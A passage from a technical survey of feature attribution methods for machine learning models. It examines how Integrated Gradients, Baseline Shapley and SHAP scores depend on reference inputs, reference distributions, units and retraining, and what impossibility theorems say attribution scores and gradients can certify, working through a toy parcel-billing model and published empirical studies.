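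The formula also shows that the size of this difference depends on the other features' reference values but not on r_i. In the parcel model, posting a third parcel at a postage of 3 raises the score for the number of parcels by 2 + (3 + r2)/2. The increase is 3.5 when r2 = 0 and 5 when r2 = 3, whatever r1 is.

According to Sundararajan and Najmi, Baseline Shapley is the only method that combines demand monotonicity with linearity, the unused-feature rule, symmetry and affine scale invariance. Integrated Gradients satisfies the other four and gives different scores, so it must violate demand monotonicity in some cases. They give no example, but one occurs for min(x1, x2) with r = (0, 0), when feature 1 rises from 0.9 to 1.1 while feature 2 stays at 1.

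| Input | Output | Integrated Gradients, x1 | Baseline Shapley, x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| (1.1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The output rises, but Integrated Gradients lowers the score of the feature responsible from 0.9 to zero, while Baseline Shapley raises it slightly. Both of the paper's claims about demand monotonicity therefore hold. The uniqueness claim is less certain because it extends a theorem about cost sharing to general models. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that earlier work criticised the same step in the paper's companion result for Integrated Gradients. Neither the derivation nor the counterexample depends on uniqueness.

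### When Integrated Gradients keeps the order of inputs

The failure has an identifiable cause. Differentiating the Integrated Gradients score of feature i with respect to x_i gives

∂A_i/∂x_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dt + (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ t · ∂²F/∂x_i² dt

with both derivatives taken at r + t(x − r). The first term is not negative if F never decreases in feature i. The second is negative when x_i is above its reference value and the feature has diminishing returns, so that each further unit adds less to the output. If the second term outweighs the first, the score falls as the feature rises. The minimum is an extreme case, because feature 1 adds nothing once it exceeds feature 2.

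This formula includes the curvature in feature i but not that feature's interactions with other features. In the parcel model that curvature is zero, so Integrated Gradients preserves the order. This also follows from its agreement with Baseline Shapley on that model.

Sun and Sundararajan note in passing that every scale-invariant path method is monotone in this sense for convex functions, by which they mean costs with increasing marginal cost. This is true when the reference lies below the input, as it always does in cost sharing, where the reference is zero. When the reference lies above the input, the second term changes sign and the claim can fail. An example is F = max(x1 + x2, 2) with r = (4, 0) and x2 = 1. This function is convex and never decreases as either feature rises, but raising x1 from 0 to 0.5 lowers feature 1's Integrated Gradients score from −2.67 to −2.8.

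### Limits of demand monotonicity

Even under Baseline Shapley, the guarantee covers only inputs that differ in a single feature. The month (2, 3) and a month of three parcels and free postage, (3, 0), differ in both features, so the axiom does not cover them. With r = (0, 0), the number of parcels scores 7 in the first month and 6 in the second. With r = (1, 1), it scores 4 and 5, so ranking the months by this score gives the opposite order.

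It also requires F to be non-decreasing at the mixed inputs that Baseline Shapley evaluates, some of which may never occur in practice. If F decreases at such an input, the order can fail to hold even if F increases with the feature on all realistic data.

Removing the reference does not guarantee this order. Sundararajan and Najmi test the variant of the Shapley formula that replaces absent features with averages over matching data points. Their model is 100·x1 + x2, and their data are the equally likely points (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x1 = 1, raising x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but under the formula the score of x2 falls from about 16.1 to −7.9. In the data, x2 = 0 occurs only with x1 = 1, so the score of x2 includes part of the effect of x1. Averaging Baseline Shapley scores over references drawn at random, independently of the explained input, does preserve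 demand monotonicity, because an average of non-negative differences is not negative.

Friedman and Moulin's results also show that the two kinds of order conflict. They consider cost-sharing methods that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing to an agent whose demand never affects the cost. Of these, the methods that satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity are exactly those that average over orders of switching, including the counterpart of Baseline Shapley. The counterpart of Integrated Gradients is the only one that satisfies both scale invariance and average cost pricing, the economic name for proportionality. No method in the class satisfies both demand monotonicity and average cost pricing. An analyst who insists that scores be proportional to feature values when the model depends only on their sum must therefore accept that, in some other model, a larger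 feature value will receive a lower score.

### Ranking by the local gradient

The local gradient does not depend on a reference, so a ranking of its entries doesn't either. In the parcel model, where the gradient is (5, 2), the number of parcels comes first. But each entry is the change in output per unit of its feature, so the ranking depends on the units. If the firm records postage in tens of dollars, the same month becomes (2, 0.3) and the gradient becomes (5, 20). Postage now comes first, although neither the bill nor the function behind it has changed.

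Replacing x_i with c·x_i + d divides the partial derivative by c, and the shift d has no effect. By choosing a unit for each feature, an analyst can put all the features with non-zero derivatives in any order of size. Sun and Sundararajan stress that units can be arbitrary. Basketball statisticians quote shooting accuracy as a percentage, but a rate between 0 and 1 would work equally well. Switching to the rate multiplies that feature's partial derivative by 100. Dimensionless quantities such as the Reynolds number of a fluid have no natural unit or zero point.

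A change of units preserves the signs and zeros of the gradient, because dividing a partial derivative by a positive c cannot change its sign or make a zero non-zero. It preserves nothing else, because any two gradients with the same pattern of signs and zeros differ only by a choice of units. A first-order finding that depends on neither the reference nor the units can therefore show whether the output rises, falls or stays level as each feature increases from x, but not which feature matters most. The same findings hold under re-encodings such as a logarithm, provided that the new scale increases with the old one and has a non-zero slope at x. If the new scale decreases as the old one increases, as when a firm records days remaining instead of days elapsed, the sign reverses and only the zeros stay the same.

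By Conditional Nonnegativity, if F never decreases in feature i, the divided score A_i/(x_i − r_i) is never negative, even when the reference is far from the input. This holds for any reference with r_i different from x_i and in any unit with positive c. The order of the divided scores is not robust in this way, because the scores have the same units as the gradient.

Multiplying each partial derivative by a change in its feature removes the feature's unit, but someone has to choose the change. Choosing the displacement x_i − r_i makes the result depend on the reference again. Another common choice, the feature's standard deviation in a data set, makes it depend on the data instead. If the number of parcels varies by 1 from month to month and the postage by 4 dollars, the products are 5 and 8, so postage ranks first. If the postage varies by only 2 dollars, the products are 5 and 4, so the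 number of parcels ranks first.

In some models all the features share a unit, as the pixels of an image do. Changing that unit for every feature divides every entry of the gradient by the same number, so the ranking by gradient stays the same as long as the features keep a common scale. This ranking shows which pixel would change the output most if its brightness rose slightly, which is a narrower question than which pixel contributed most.

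### Correlated features and retraining

The results so far concern a single model, but rankings can also change when the model changes and the reference stays fixed. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a limit that arises from changing the model. They consider models of the same type trained with different random seeds, and rank features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values. They ask for three properties. A faithful ranking places feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j the larger importance. A stable ranking is the same for every trained model. A complete ranking orders every pair of features; "complete" here does not mean that the scores sum to a difference in output.

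A ranking cannot be faithful, stable and complete at once if some pair of features has one order of importance in one trained model and the opposite order in another. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. The order is then wrong for one of the models, so the ranking is not faithful.

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. The result is relevant because correlated features tend to satisfy that assumption. Suppose that two features are always equal in the data. The models F = x1 and F = x2 then make identical predictions on all of it. At x = (2, 2) with r = (0, 0), the first gives scores of 2 and 0, and the second gives 0 and 2. Any other reference drawn from the data also has two equal values, and the models still assign the whole score to different features,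 so agreeing on a reference could not reconcile them.

For less extreme cases the evidence is empirical. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets, and think the true share is probably higher because their test often misses instability. On a breast-cancer data set, retraining reversed the order of a correlated pair about 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. They checked their theorems with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms the deductions but not the assumptions about how training behaves. They describe their formulas for the size of the effect as order-of-magnitude predictions.

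Their remedy is to average the importances over many trained models and report ties. The ties are necessary because the averages for features that play interchangeable roles approach the same value, so which one ranks slightly higher in a finite set of models is still a matter of chance.

The same proof works with references in place of models. If two references give opposite orders for a pair of features, any ranking that orders the pair contradicts the scores from one of them. For a smooth model, such references exist arbitrarily close to x whenever either feature has a non-zero partial derivative at x and the reference can move in any direction. The analyst must then either limit the permitted references or leave the pair unranked.

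## Does averaging over many references remove the dependence?

When two references produce opposite rankings of the features, an analyst can average the scores over both, or over thousands of references, instead of choosing one. The references come from a set or distribution Q, called the reference distribution. The score of feature i is then the average of A_i(x, r) over references r from Q.

Applied to Integrated Gradients, this gives Expected Gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues that usually takes the training data as Q. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, write it as a single expectation, in which r comes from Q and t is uniform between 0 and 1:

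E[ (x_i − r_i) · ∂F/∂x_i(r + t(x − r)) ]

For each draw, a program samples one reference and one value of t, computes one gradient, and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the reference. It averages these products over many draws, so it doesn't need to compute a full integral for each reference.

Sundararajan and Najmi define the Shapley counterpart, Random Baseline Shapley. Here v(S) is the average output when the features in S keep their values from x and the others take theirs from a random reference. The Shapley formula is linear in v, so this gives the same scores as computing Baseline Shapley for each reference and averaging the results, which is what SHAP does in its most common form.

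Averaging over many references avoids some problems of using a single one. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. If the reference is the zero vector, blood sugar gets a score of zero because it matches the reference, just as black pixels do when the reference is a black image. Using real patients as references avoids this. An image of random noise can also match the input at a few pixels by chance, and averaging over many such images evens out the resulting zero scores. Averaging also keeps any single arbitrary reference from deciding the result. With 1,000 equally weighted references, replacing one changes a feature's score by only a thousandth of the difference between the scores that the old and new references would each give on their own.

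Averaging over many references requires the analyst to choose a distribution. Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this merely postpones the problem, and in general it does. A single reference is a distribution with all its weight on one input, so choosing a distribution allows at least as much freedom as choosing a single reference. Averaging also preserves completeness, so the averaged scores sum to F(x) minus the average of F(r). Two distributions with different average values of F(r) must therefore give different scores.

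In the parcel model, F = 2·x1 + x1·x2 at x = (2, 3), the number of parcels has a score of 7 for the reference (0, 0) and −3.5 for (3, 0). If the analyst gives (3, 0) a weight of p and (0, 0) a weight of 1 − p, the averaged score is 7 − 10.5p, which is positive when p is below two thirds and negative when p is above it. The calculations for this model and the general rule below follow from the definitions and do not come from a publication.

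### Means and products

In a linear model, averaging b_i·(x_i − r_i) over many references gives b_i·(x_i − m_i), where m_i is the average reference value of feature i. The scores are therefore the same as those from using the mean of the references as the only reference.

The parcel model needs one more number. Multiplying out its Integrated Gradients scores and averaging gives

average A_1 = 7 − 3.5·m1 + m2 − q/2

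average A_2 = 3 + 1.5·m1 − m2 − q/2

where q is the average of the product r1·r2. Two distributions with the same means can therefore give different scores. The table shows three, and also gives the shared-reference differences between x and the month y = (1, 5). A negative postage would be a rebate from the courier.

| Reference distribution | Means | q | Averaged scores at x | Shared-reference differences |
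|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half (0, 0), half (3, 0) | 1.5 and 0 | 0 | 1.75 and 5.25 | 4 and −1 |
| Half (0, −1), half (3, 1) | 1.5 and 0 | 1.5 | 1 and 4.5 | 4 and −1 |
| Half (0, 1), half (3, −1) | 1.5 and 0 | −1.5 | 2.5 and 6 | 4 and −1 |

The last two distributions contain the same numbers of parcels and the same postages, paired differently. Matching each feature's distribution to the data therefore does not determine the scores. A program that shuffles each column separately before drawing references changes q to m1·m2, and both distributions then give 1.75 and 5.25.

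The differences between the two months are the same in all three rows. The term −q/2 involves only the references, so it appears in the scores at both x and y and cancels in their difference. The means do not cancel, so the differences equal those for a single reference at the means, (1.5, 0).

The order of the two features also depends only on the means here, because both averaged scores contain the same term, −q/2. Postage scores 3.5 higher in every row.

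Sturmfels and colleagues consider Gaussian noise centred on the explained input, a distribution that looks natural for images. In the parcel model, this gives m1 = 2, m2 = 3 and, with independent noise, q = 6. Oddly, both averaged scores are then exactly zero for any amount of noise, because the scores from references on opposite sides of x cancel.

### The rule for polynomial models

The same pattern holds for any polynomial model of degree d, where d is the largest number of feature values multiplied together in one term. The averaged scores depend on Q only through the averages of products of up to d reference values, and the shared-reference differences depend only on the averages of products of up to d − 1 values.

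To see why, take one term of the model, such as x1·x2², which has degree 3. Its Integrated Gradients score contains the factor x_i − r_i and two more factors from the partial derivative, each a mixture of values from x and r. Multiplying these out gives a sum of products with three factors each. Averaging over references replaces the r part of each product with its average over Q. A product with no factor from x is the same for both explained inputs, x and y, so it cancels in the difference. Every remaining product has at least one factor from x or y, and therefore at most two from r. The same argument works for any degree. It also works for Baseline Shapley, because switching some features to their reference values doesn't change the number of factors.

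For a linear model, d − 1 is zero and the reference cancels completely. For a quadratic model, such as the parcel model, the differences depend on the references only through their means. For a cubic model, two sets of references with the same means can still give different results. With F = x1·x2², for example, feature 1's difference between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0) is 0 if every reference is (0, 0). If half the references are (0, −1) and half are (0, 1), the means are still zero, but the difference is 1/3 because the average of r2² is 1 instead of 0.

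If a model is not a polynomial, its averaged scores may depend on any aspect of the reference distribution. For the courier who charges 1 for each kilogram above 10, the averaged score of an 8-kilogram parcel is minus the average charge on the reference parcels. This score is 0 if every reference weighs 10 kilograms and −2.5 if half weigh 5 and half weigh 15, although the mean weight is 10 kilograms in both cases.

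### Random samples of references

Even an analyst who has chosen a distribution, such as the training data, rarely averages over all of it. SHAP software uses a sample, called the background data set, and the documentation suggests about 100 rows. Two analysts with the same model, input and intended distribution can therefore get different scores.

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of the effect in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths among 44,918 intensive-care admissions in the MIMIC-III database. For each of several background sizes from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 background sets and used each to rank the variables by total absolute SHAP value over 13,476 admissions. To compare two rankings, they adapted BLEU, a score for machine translation. Their version splits each ranking into quarters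 and measures how many neighbouring pairs of variables the two rankings share within each quarter, with a score of 1 for identical rankings.

The average score for order rose from 0.432 with 100 references to 0.644 with 1,000. A looser measure, based only on whether the same variables fall in each quarter, rose from 0.868 to 0.924. The top and bottom quarters were steadier than the middle ones. With 100 references, the second quarter scored only 0.269 for order.

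The level of the order score is hard to interpret because the formula includes a fourth root, so a quarter with half its pairs in common scores 0.84. The paper's worked example is also wrong by its own formula, which gives 0.5 where the paper prints 0.25. The trend in the score is clearer, and it accompanied a fall in the variance of the SHAP values. For age, the summed variance dropped from 153 to 11. But the study covers one data set and one network, and its rankings are over thousands of patients, which should make them steadier than a ranking for one patient.

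Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at single predictions in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*. They trained decision trees, random forests, XGBoost, a plain neural network and the FT-Transformer (a neural network for tabular data) on each of four data sets: two on credit (German Credit and Give Me Some Credit), one on income and one on diabetes. They then computed SHAP values with 100 references for each of five random seeds, and compared all ten pairs of runs for each input.

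The references came from four methods. Random sampling takes rows from the training data. PredStrat takes equal numbers of rows, where possible, from five bands of predicted probability. CTE ("compress then explain") selects rows that together resemble the whole data set. K-Means replaces the data with 100 cluster centres.

For the FT-Transformer, the leading feature differed between two runs at these rates:

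| Data set | Rows | Features | Random sampling | CTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 42.9% | 32.0% |

On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature differed between at least two of the five random samples for 67.7% of borrowers, even though the model and the borrower stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues found that the scores themselves changed little, with the distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeding their threshold for a large change. Small changes can reorder features whose scores are close together, and a reader who sees only the ranking cannot tell how close the scores were.

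SHAP has a second source of randomness, because with many features the software also samples the sets S in the Shapley formula. Hwang and colleagues warn that their seeds don't fully control this step. But with ten features or fewer their runs cover every set, so on Give Me Some Credit the references are the likely cause of the disagreement between runs. The diabetes results support this, since the disagreement fell to about zero when the background was the full training set. On German Credit, which has 16 features, the two neural networks' top three features still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons under the three schemes other than K-Means.

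Larger samples reduce the variation between runs. With random sampling on Give Me Some Credit, the FT-Transformer's top three features differed between runs in 49% of comparisons with 100 references and 19% with 1,600. Larger samples also take longer to compute, and one configuration with 100 references and 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. As the sample grows, the sampling error vanishes and the scores converge to those for the training data as a whole, but they still depend on the choice of that distribution.

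Repeated K-Means runs agreed closely with one another. But for the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, their top three features differed from those for the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random sampling and 16% for CTE. Hwang and colleagues explain that the compressed background defines a different quantity, so the gap is not simply an estimation error.

The parcel model shows how this can happen. Weighted cluster centres have the same mean as the data but lose the variation within each cluster. If K-Means merges (0, −1) and (3, 1) into their centre, (1.5, 0), the scores change from 1 and 4.5 to 1.75 and 5.25. Every rerun would agree on the new scores. (The software also rounds the centres to values in the data, which can shift the mean slightly.)

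### References chosen by the model's output

Two proposals from 2026 try to make the choice of reference less arbitrary by specifying what the model should output for it rather than what it should look like.

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, asks why the model predicts F(x) rather than a neutral value. The neutral value is the average outcome for regression and the overall frequency of each class for classification. Many inputs usually produce a neutral output, so he takes the data distribution restricted to those inputs as Q and averages Integrated Gradients over it. Because few data points are exactly neutral, his method weights each point less the further its output is from the neutral value, then adjusts the weights slightly so that the average output is exactly neutral. The scores sum to F(x) minus the neutral value.

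Hentschel points out that every distribution with a neutral average output gives this same total, but the split among the features depends on the distribution. Suppose the neutral bill in the parcel model is 4. The references (2, 0) and (1, 2) both give a bill of 4, but the first gives scores of 0 and 6 and the second gives 4.5 and 1.5. Where the average falls between these pairs depends on how common such months are in the data.

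Hentschel's example is F = (x1 − 1)² + x2, with both features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The neutral value is 2, but the output at the mean input is 1, so that input is not neutral. Expected Gradients over all the data has the right average output, but its scores still differ from his by −0.44 for x1 and +0.44 for x2. These offsets are the same at every input because the model is additive. Hentschel calls them bias, but they are bias only if his question is the right one. Expected Gradients correctly addresses a different question, how x compares with a randomly drawn input.

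In a neural network that predicts house prices in Ames, Iowa, the choice made little difference to overall feature importance, with a correlation of 0.996 between his method and Expected Gradients. For individual houses, the most important feature changed in roughly 17% to 20% of cases when he compared his method with Expected Gradients and with a mean-input reference. On small images of handwritten digits, his method and Expected Gradients agreed on the most important pixel in only about 55% of cases.

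The proposal narrows the choice of reference but leaves several decisions open. Hentschel acknowledges that other questions need other references, so someone asking why a bank rejected an application might compare it with accepted ones. The analyst must also decide which population supplies the data and how close to neutral a point must be, which Hentschel sets by a rule of thumb, such as the fifth percentile of the distances from the neutral output. The neutral prediction itself depends on the loss function, because he defines it as the best constant prediction for the task, which is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

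*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026), a method for image classifiers, specifies the reference only as an output, the prediction that gives every class the same probability. It starts at the explained image and changes it step by step, so that the predicted probabilities approximately follow the shortest path to that uniform prediction. The length of the shortest path is the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The method adds up the gradients of the explained class's score along the way and reverses the sign, so that the attributions describe the move from the final image back to the original.

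Uniform probabilities are only one way to represent a lack of information. About 6.7% of the borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset became seriously delinquent. Hentschel's neutral prediction for such data would be close to 6.7%, while the uniform prediction would be 50%. These are about 2.6 apart on the log-odds scale, so the total to be divided among the features would differ by about 2.6 for every borrower, depending on which prediction is the reference. Martino and Tschiatschek allow targets other than uniform probabilities, including a tie between two chosen classes.

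Many images can produce the same prediction, so the target does not determine the final image. The one the method reaches depends on limits on the size of each step, a damping term that stabilizes the steps, and a penalty for rough changes to the image. The method may also fail to reach the uniform prediction. Martino and Tschiatschek found that limiting how far the image moves at each step usually made the numerical sums more accurate but left the final prediction further from uniform. They also note that these settings make the path depend on how the input is represented.

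Apart from numerical error, completeness holds, but only when the reference is the final image that the method actually reaches. Each explained image has its own final image, so the reference outputs may not cancel when one image's scores are subtracted from another's, even in the totals.

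## What can these quantities certify about a model?

Choosing a reference input, or a distribution of references, determines the scores but does not settle what a reader may conclude from them. A bank that sees a positive score for income may want to tell an applicant that a higher income would help. A hospital that sees a score near zero for a watermark on an X-ray may want to conclude that its model ignores the watermark. A quantity certifies such a statement if, given the analyst's other assumptions, the statement is true of every model that could have produced the quantity. A single such model for which the statement is false is enough to rule out certification.

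Another model can have the same scores as the parcel model, F = 2·x1 + x1·x2, but respond differently to an extra parcel. At x = (2, 3) with reference (0, 0), the number of parcels (x1) scores 7 and the postage (x2) scores 3, and one more parcel adds 5 to the bill. Suppose a second courier bills G = f1(x1) + x2, where f1(x1) is 8·x1 up to the first parcel and 9 − x1 beyond it. Like F, G gives a bill of 10 at (2, 3) and 0 at (0, 0). G is additive, so its scores are f1(2) − f1(0) = 7 and 3 − 0 = 3. But a third parcel lowers this bill from 10 to 9, so the scores 7 and 3 do not certify that the bill rises with the number of parcels. Like this example, the results below follow from the definitions unless a source is named.

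### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs of models exist for almost any question about local behaviour. It treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test about how the output varies when feature i moves within a distance δ of its value in x and the other features stay fixed. For example, the null hypothesis could be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. A test is any rule that takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

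Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by its worst case. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, that the rule does not reject it. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the alternative, that the rule rejects the null hypothesis. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives 0.5 for both, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two values sum to 1 for every rule that ignores the scores, and they call this random guessing.

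Their main theorem is that for any complete and linear attribution method, no rule can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

For the last step of the proof, suppose that two models, one satisfying each hypothesis, have the same scores. The rule depends only on the scores, so it rejects with the same probability p in both cases. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p.

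To build the two models, start with any behaviour g(x_i) on the interval from x_i − δ to x_i + δ. Continue it outside the interval with a straight line in feature i, and let the model ignore all other features. By completeness, the score of feature i is g(x_i) − F(r), and the slope β of the straight line determines F(r). If the reference value lies below the interval, the score equals any chosen number φ when

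β = [φ − g(x_i) + g(x_i − δ)] / (x_i − δ − r_i)

For the second courier's f1, δ is 1, g(2) is 7 and g(1) is 8, so a score of 7 requires a slope of 8 between zero and one parcel. This construction can give the same φ to two models with opposite behaviour near x. It also works for a reference distribution, as long as some of its references have a value of feature i outside the interval.

The theorem requires a model class that contains these piecewise functions. Bilodeau and colleagues note that ReLU networks of moderate size can represent them. The theorem does not cover linear models, for which a score and its reference determine the slope whenever x_i differs from r_i.

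This theorem uses a weaker definition of "linear" than the usual axiom, which covers weighted sums of any two models. Bilodeau and colleagues require only that, in an additive model, feature i receives the score it would have if f_i were the whole model. The usual axiom and the unused-feature rule together imply this condition. It is enough for the proof because the constructed models are additive, so the theorem also covers complete methods that break the usual axiom when features interact.

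One study of clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem does not cover this case directly, because a criterion is either applied or not, and the proof needs features with more than a few possible values. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion that raises the ratio by 0.1 on its own and lowers it by 0.1 alongside a second criterion has a Baseline Shapley score of zero.

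### More references, and what a score does certify

The scores for a finite list of references, unlike the scores for all references together, do not determine even the sign of the model's slope in one feature. For any such list, some polynomial h in feature i alone is zero at x_i and at every reference value on the list, but has slope c at x_i, where c can be any number. By the usual linearity axiom, replacing F with F + h changes none of the scores. The outputs at x and at the references also stay the same, but the slope at x changes by c.

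Even a single non-zero score for feature i, under Integrated Gradients or Baseline Shapley, certifies that the model depends on that feature somewhere in the box between r and x. The divided Integrated Gradients score, A_i/(x_i − r_i), is the average partial derivative with respect to feature i along the line from r to x. If that derivative is continuous, it equals the average at some point on the line, but the score doesn't determine which point. In the parcel model with reference (0, 0), the average is 3.5, and the derivative takes this value at the midpoint, (1, 1.5).

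If the model's curvature is bounded, the divided score also limits what the slope at x can be. By the bound given earlier for local gradients, the slope at x lies within L·‖x − r‖/2 of the divided score, where L limits how fast the slope changes with distance. For the number of parcels, L is 1 and the distance from (0, 0) to (2, 3) is about 3.6, so the slope at x must lie between 1.7 and 5.3, and its true value is 5. The curvature bound rules out the second courier's tariff, whose slope jumps from 8 to −1. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for piecewise linear models with limited slopes, so a bound on steepness alone is not enough.

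### How often is the sign wrong?

The theorem concerns the worst case, and a typical model might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues examine this using the models F = a·x1ⁿ − x1, where n is at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They explain the input x1 = 1 with a reference distribution for which the average of r1ⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1. They report that the score and the slope then have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models.

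The slope is n·a − 1, which is positive when a exceeds 1/n. In the proof, the score is a·(1 − average of r1ⁿ) − 1, which is positive only when a exceeds some number greater than 2. The slope and score therefore have opposite signs whenever a is between 1/2 and 2, which has a probability of about 0.286. But the last term of the score should be −(1 − average of r1), so the proof relies on the unstated assumption that the references have a mean of zero.

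The missing assumption affects how often the sign is wrong. With n = 2 and references of −0.8 and 0.8 in equal parts, the sign is wrong for about 31% of the models. With the single reference 0.8, which also satisfies the stated condition, it is wrong for only about 2%.

### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They used five tabular data sets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image data sets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained each network's predictions on 20 test examples. On images, they tested only a sample of ten pixels.

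The experiments used two tasks. The recourse task was to determine whether raising a feature increases the output more than lowering it does. The spurious-feature task was to determine whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. The true answers came from 20 copies of each example in which one feature was moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. A network counted as sensitive to the feature if its output varied more than it did for 80% of comparable changes. The tests compared the score, or its absolute value for spurious features, with 40 thresholds.

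SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than chance on some tabular tasks but failed on others. Every method was close to chance on the image data sets. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simple enough for a gradient to describe them over the tested range.

The design of the recourse test may explain part of this result. In that test, a high score counts as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. But in a linear model, a feature with a positive slope gets a negative score whenever its value is below the reference. If features are above and below their reference values equally often, the test does no better than chance even on a linear model, although dividing each score by x_i − r_i would give the exact slope.

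Their comparison of two references for Integrated Gradients fits this explanation. The zero vector, which is the average input in the rescaled tabular data, generally did worse than a reference with every feature at its minimum. The second reference avoids the sign problem because no feature lies below its minimum. But it was also often near chance, so the design of the test cannot fully explain the results.

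### What a gradient certifies

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a positive result for the local gradient. The task is to distinguish models whose output changes by at most δε/2 for every step of up to δ in feature i from models whose output changes by more than δε for some such step. They claim that for every ε there is a radius δ at which a gradient-based test has specificity and sensitivity of 1.

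The proof takes δ from the definition of the derivative, which gives a suitable radius for each model separately, but the claim needs one radius for the whole class. No radius works if the class contains every model with a gradient at x. For example, a constant model and the model C·(z_i − x_i)², where z is the input and C is larger than ε/δ, both have a slope of zero at x. But when z_i moves δ away from x_i, the second model's output changes by C·δ², which is more than δε.

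If the models in the class share a smoothness bound, the gradient can distinguish sensitive models from insensitive ones for small enough steps. Suppose that in every model, the slope for feature i changes by at most L per unit of that feature. Over a step of δ, the output then differs from the gradient's prediction by at most L·δ²/2. In absolute value, the slope is therefore at most ε/2 + L·δ/2 in an insensitive model and above ε − L·δ/2 in a sensitive one. If δ is at most ε/(2L), a threshold of 3ε/4 separates the two ranges.

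Attribution scores can fail even in this smoother class. The model (L/2)·(z_i − m)², with m halfway between r_i and x_i, has the same output at r and x. Its only feature therefore scores zero, as it would in a constant model. But the slope at x has absolute value L·|x_i − r_i|/2, which is at least ε once r_i is at least 2ε/L from x_i, so the model then counts as sensitive. So under this bound, Bilodeau and colleagues are right that gradients can succeed at this task where complete and linear methods fail.

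The same bound gives a guarantee for a single explanation. If feature i changes by s and the other features stay fixed, the change in output differs from s·∂F/∂x_i(x) by at most L·s²/2. The output therefore moves in the direction that the gradient predicts for every step with

|s| < 2·|∂F/∂x_i(x)| / L

If a building's energy use is (x1 − 20)², where x1 is the outdoor temperature, then at 25 degrees the slope is 10 and L is 2. Any fall in temperature of less than 10 degrees therefore lowers energy use. This limit is exact, because at 15 degrees energy use is back at its original value of 25. In the parcel model, the slope for the number of parcels does not depend on that number, so L is zero and the slope gives the right direction of change for steps of any size.

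If several features change together by amounts v, the gradient predicts a change of Σ v_i·∂F/∂x_i(x). The predicted direction is guaranteed if the absolute value of this sum exceeds L·‖v‖²/2, where L now bounds how fast the whole gradient changes. Suppose the firm posts one more parcel and pays 2 dollars less postage per parcel. The gradient (5, 2) predicts a rise of 5 − 4 = 1. With L = 1, the threshold is 2.5, so the direction is not guaranteed, and the bill in fact falls from 10 to 9.

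Finding L is the hard part, because sampling slopes at many inputs gives only a lower bound on it. In a ReLU network, the slope can jump at a kink, so no finite L holds across the kink and the guarantee extends only to the edge of the linear region around x. Without a known L, a non-zero partial derivative still certifies whether the output rises or falls for small enough steps, but not how small the steps must be. A partial derivative of zero certifies no direction, since z², −z² and z³ all have a slope of zero at z = 0.

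### Where gradients mislead

A zero gradient often occurs when a model saturates, meaning that its output has stopped responding to a feature. The model 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) equals x1 up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, so its gradient at x1 = 2 is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues used this example to argue against gradients, because Integrated Gradients with reference 0 gives x1 the full output of 1. The zero gradient does mean that small changes to x1 have no effect at that point, but not that the model ignores x1, because the output falls once x1 drops below 1.

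In a classifier, the gradient may describe a number that has no effect on the predictions. Many networks compute one number per class, called a logit, and convert the logits ℓ_1, ℓ_2, … into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p_k = exp(ℓ_k) / [exp(ℓ_1) + exp(ℓ_2) + …]

Adding the same function u(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(u(x)), so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of u, which can be any vector. Attribution scores for a logit also change, because linearity adds the scores of u to them. An analyst can avoid this by explaining a probability or the difference between two logits, since u cancels in both.

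Gradients also depend on how the model behaves at inputs that never occur. Suppose a function c(x) is zero on all realistic data, as x₂ − 2x₁ is when the second feature is always twice the first. Adding k(x)·c(x) to the model changes no prediction on the data but changes the gradient there by k(x) times the gradient of c. If c varies with feature i, a developer can choose k so that the slope for feature i is zero at every data point. Someone who inspected only the gradients would then conclude that small changes to the feature have no effect.

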